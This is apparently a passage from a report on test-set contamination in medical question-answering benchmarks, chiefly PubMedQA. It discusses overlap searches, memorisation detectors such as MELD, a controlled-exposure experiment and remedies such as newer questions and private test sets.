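Labels can reach a model through instruction tuning, a stage of training in which the model learns from many written tasks and their answers. Researchers often build these tasks from existing datasets. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 1,600 of these tasks, and Google used a similar collection, called Flan, to train Flan-PaLM.

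If a collection of training tasks contains PubMedQA items, every model trained on it has had at least label exposure, even if the developer never chose PubMedQA as training material. To check a particular model, one can look for PubMedQA in the collection's list of tasks, then compare the PubMed numbers of the items with those of the 500 test questions. The comparison is needed because a task that used only the development half would not contaminate the test. The result would affect how to interpret Flan-PaLM's score of 79.0%.

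Google has been more specific about the training data for later models. The question sets it lists for fine-tuning Med-PaLM 2 do not include PubMedQA. It did use PubMedQA's training questions for MedGemma, according to *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* (2026). MedGemma learned from the responses and probabilities that another model, the "teacher", produced for those questions. Google has not released the list of questions, so outsiders cannot check which ones it used.

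A model may already have trained on the questions in a new test made from PubMedQA's training half, such as the one in that 2026 study. The same problem may also apply to Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiments with shortened abstracts, which tested MedGemma on all 1,000 questions, up to half of which may have been in its training data. Even so, the larger MedGemma scored only 38.2% with the whole abstract, so exposure evidently did not guarantee a good score in that set-up.

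### Med-PaLM 2's overlap search

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* reports that Google's team searched for the test questions in the training data of PaLM 2, the general model underlying Med-PaLM 2. The search flagged a question if a training document contained the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters of it.

The team left the answer options out of the search because websites order and format them differently. A flagged question may therefore have appeared in the training data without its answer, and the team could not reliably tell when this had happened.

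For PubMedQA, the search flagged 6 of the 500 questions. A second search, with the threshold lowered to 120 characters, flagged 67.

| Threshold | Questions flagged | Accuracy on flagged | Accuracy on the rest | Rest minus flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 characters | 6 (1.2%) | 66.7% | 74.1% | 7.4 points (−16.6 to 44.3) |
| 120 characters | 67 (13.4%) | 73.1% | 74.1% | 1.0 points (−9.1 to 13.3) |

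In both searches, Med-PaLM 2 did slightly worse on the flagged questions, whereas memorisation should have made it do better. But the first search flagged only six questions, of which the model answered four correctly, and one more right answer would have raised its score from 66.7% to 83.3%. The interval for that result ranges from a 16.6-point advantage on flagged questions to a 44.3-point disadvantage. The second search flagged 67 questions, but its interval is still too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

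Even if Med-PaLM 2 had memorized all four of its right answers to the questions the first search flagged, counting them as wrong would lower its overall accuracy by only 0.8 points. The larger uncertainty is about the other 494 questions, which the comparison treats as unseen. Any exposed questions that the search missed are in the wrong group and make the two groups look more alike.

#### Why 1.2% looks low

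The titles used as PubMedQA's questions appear on PubMed, on journal websites and in the reference lists of other papers. A search for titles alone should have found far more than six, unless PaLM 2's training data contained very little medical literature.

The paper doesn't specify whether the searched text included the abstract, but that text was probably the title and context together, which are much longer than the title alone. Lowering the threshold in the second search couldn't add titles shorter than 120 characters, because both searches require a question that short to match in full. Most titles are that short, yet the number flagged rose from 6 to 67.

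Question length also helps to explain the differences between test sets. The table includes average lengths from *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Test set | Average length in tokens | Flagged at 512 characters | Flagged at 120 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 18.7 | 21.4% | 24.4% |
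| MMLU (six medical subjects of a general knowledge test) | 55.9 | 29.9% | 40.3% |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 167.1 | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| PubMedQA | 316.1 | 1.2% | 13.4% |

A short exam question counts as overlapping if one web page repeats it, but an abstract counts only if 512 characters in a row (about 80 words) match. Small differences can break the match. For example, PubMed prints labels such as "METHODS" inside a structured abstract, so a prompt that omits them no longer matches across sections. PubMedQA's 1.2% therefore can't be compared directly with MedMCQA's 21.4%.

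A 120-character match is only about 18 words, shorter than many sentences in an abstract, yet the search found none for 433 of the questions. Either PaLM 2's training data lacked most of the source abstracts, or it contained them in an altered form. Neither search covered the conclusions, so neither shows how often the training data included the answers.

In the first search, only MedMCQA had a statistically significant difference. Med-PaLM 2 was 4.6 points more accurate on the flagged MedMCQA questions than on the rest (interval 1.3 to 7.7). With the lower threshold, the team reports a significant difference for only one set, but its table shows two, MedMCQA and the professional medicine part of MMLU. These results don't prove that exposure helped, because questions that many websites repeat may concern well-known facts, which a model could learn without seeing the question.

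### Tests that need no access to the training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test question. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) introduced MELD, the "memorization effects Levenshtein detector", which prompts a model to reproduce a test item and measures how close the output comes to the original. The name refers to the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another.

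GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension test, with 99% overlap in 17% of cases. On paywalled official US licensing exam material, its overlap never reached 50%. The researchers describe MELD, their method for detecting memorized text, as having high precision but unknown recall. A near-perfect reproduction is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training, but a failure to reproduce it shows little because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The same group repeated this warning in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023).

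Shao and colleagues applied MELD to eight medical test sets, including PubMedQA, while building MedicalAgentsBench, a collection of 862 hard questions. They gave each model the first half of a question and compared its continuation with the real second half. For OpenAI's models the median similarity was 20% to 25%. Several open models scored much higher, and some reproduced questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with over 95% of the characters correct.

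The team then limited its main comparison of reasoning methods to OpenAI's models because it judged them to have the lowest risk of contamination. That inference is doubtful because the test's recall is unknown. The low scores show only that these models did not recite the questions.

The value of 0.65 for PubMedQA in a supplementary table of MedicalAgentsBench is a measure of agreement between raters, not of contamination. Four medical students judged how many reasoning steps each question required, on a five-level scale, using 20 questions from each set. The value is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, and it means that the students agreed fairly well about PubMedQA. Their agreement was 0.73 for MedQA and only 0.11 for MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US licensing exam.

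MELD is particularly weak on PubMedQA because each item consists mostly of its abstract. A model that recites the second half of an item may have learned it from PubMed without ever seeing the dataset. At best, MELD can detect context exposure, which is the least important kind.

In 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed 14 models only the answer choices of exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four, as judged by a language model. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that memorisation was not the main source of their scores. The method can't work on PubMedQA, where the choices are always yes, no and maybe.

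PubMedQA removes the conclusion from each abstract, so a tester could give a model the remaining context and ask it to write the conclusion. A conclusion can be worded in so many ways that a nearly word-for-word match would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the original.

### What the models' mistakes reveal

Published scores already contain some evidence about label exposure, because a model that remembered the labels would not make certain mistakes.

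- **Inconclusive studies.** A model that had memorised the labels would do as well on "maybe" questions as on the others. GPT-6 Sol and Jev got only about a quarter of them right. If either model knew some of the labels by heart and always used them, its memory can't have covered much more than that share.
- **Doubtful labels.** All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered "yes" to the follicle question. None of them repeated the recorded "maybe".
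- **Hard questions.** MedicalAgentsBench includes 100 PubMedQA questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. A model that had memorised the labels would stand out on them. The ten models scored between 8.8% and 16.2%, all well below the 33% expected from blind guessing. They apparently shared the same "wrong" answers, which also suggests that many of the hard questions have debatable labels.
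- **Questions without abstracts.** None of the 14 models tested on PubMedQA without the abstract scored more than 55.8%. A model that could recall the labels from the titles should have done much better.

This is fairly good evidence that the models had not memorised the whole test. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since a model may remember some labels or use them only when other evidence is weak. It is also weak evidence about whether they had seen the papers' conclusions, because a model that remembered every conclusion would still miss "maybe" questions, where many of the conclusions favour yes or no.

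### Measuring the effect of exposure

The best way to measure how exposure affects a score is to control the exposure. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with 2,048 invented programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task offers four plausible values, only one of which makes the program work. Nothing in the task reveals which one, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess.

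1. Singh divided the tasks at random, within balanced groups, into halves A and B.
2. Singh trained two add-ons (small sets of extra weights) for the same model. One learned the answers to half A, and the other learned the answers to half B. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data.
3. Both versions of the model then attempted all the tasks.
4. For each task, Singh compared the version that had seen the answer with the version that had not.

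The main weakness of overlap searches is that the flagged questions may be easier than the rest. This design avoids that problem because each task serves as its own comparison. Both versions also had the same amount of extra training, so the amount of training can't explain a difference between them.

| Model and task type | Accuracy if not exposed | Accuracy if exposed | Gain in points | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain on restructured tasks |
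|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Exposure raised accuracy in every case, and all the 95% intervals exclude zero. The gains are small for answers that appeared 64 times, closing 4% to 14% of the gap between the unexposed score and a perfect score. If the same proportion applied to a model with 78% accuracy on PubMedQA, exposure would add about one to three points. That is too little to explain the model's score but enough to change its rank among models with similar scores.

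This is only a rough illustration. Singh's tasks depend entirely on a hidden answer, whereas a model answering PubMedQA questions can usually work out the answer from the abstract. The add-ons also ran at reduced strength, and the gains varied more than threefold between cases. Singh therefore warns against treating the gains as a universal correction for contaminated scores.

Researchers could apply the same design to PubMedQA by training one copy of a model on half of the test questions with their labels and another copy on the other half. Using the source abstracts instead of the labels would measure conclusion exposure, which is more common and harder to detect.

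### Remedies

Cheng and colleagues describe several projects that paraphrase test questions so that models can't recognise them. Singh found that rewording a task removed almost none of the gain from earlier exposure to it, which is discouraging for this approach. Reversing an abstract's results, as in the altered versions of the statin abstract, would work better.

**Questions from newer papers.** A paper published after a model's training data ends can't have given it any of the four kinds of exposure. Researchers keep writing titles that are questions, and PubMed records when each paper was published. Jin and colleagues counted 120,000 suitable articles in 2019, collected over about three decades, or roughly 4,000 a year. If half of the titles suit a yes, no or maybe answer, researchers could build a new test of 500 questions every year, although people would still have to label them.

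A lower score on the new questions would not prove contamination, because they might be harder or the new annotators might use "maybe" differently. The testers would need people to answer both sets under the same conditions. GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to a popular set of school mathematics problems, matches the original in difficulty and in the share of problems that people solve, according to Cheng and colleagues. If people did equally well on old and new PubMedQA questions and a model did worse on the new ones, the most likely reason would be its exposure to the old ones. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen a paper's findings, which may have appeared earlier in a preprint or conference abstract.

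Models cannot have seen the labels of BioASQ's yearly questions before the organisers release them after the challenge. However, the abstracts that answer the questions are already public, so a model may have seen their conclusions in training. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on old BioASQ questions, so its score of 84.3% without a search could reflect medical knowledge, exposure to the questions, or both.

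**Private test sets.** MedMCQA's developers keep the labels of its official test set secret and score submissions themselves. This prevents label exposure but is inconvenient for researchers. Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 of the public validation questions instead, as an earlier study had done. Secret labels would do little to protect PubMedQA, because anyone can look up a paper's conclusion on PubMed and usually infer the label from it. A system that searches the web during the test can do the same, a problem that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines on PubMedQA and other medical sets. Developers of a test made from published papers would also have to keep their choice of papers secret, and even then the papers might be in a model's training data.
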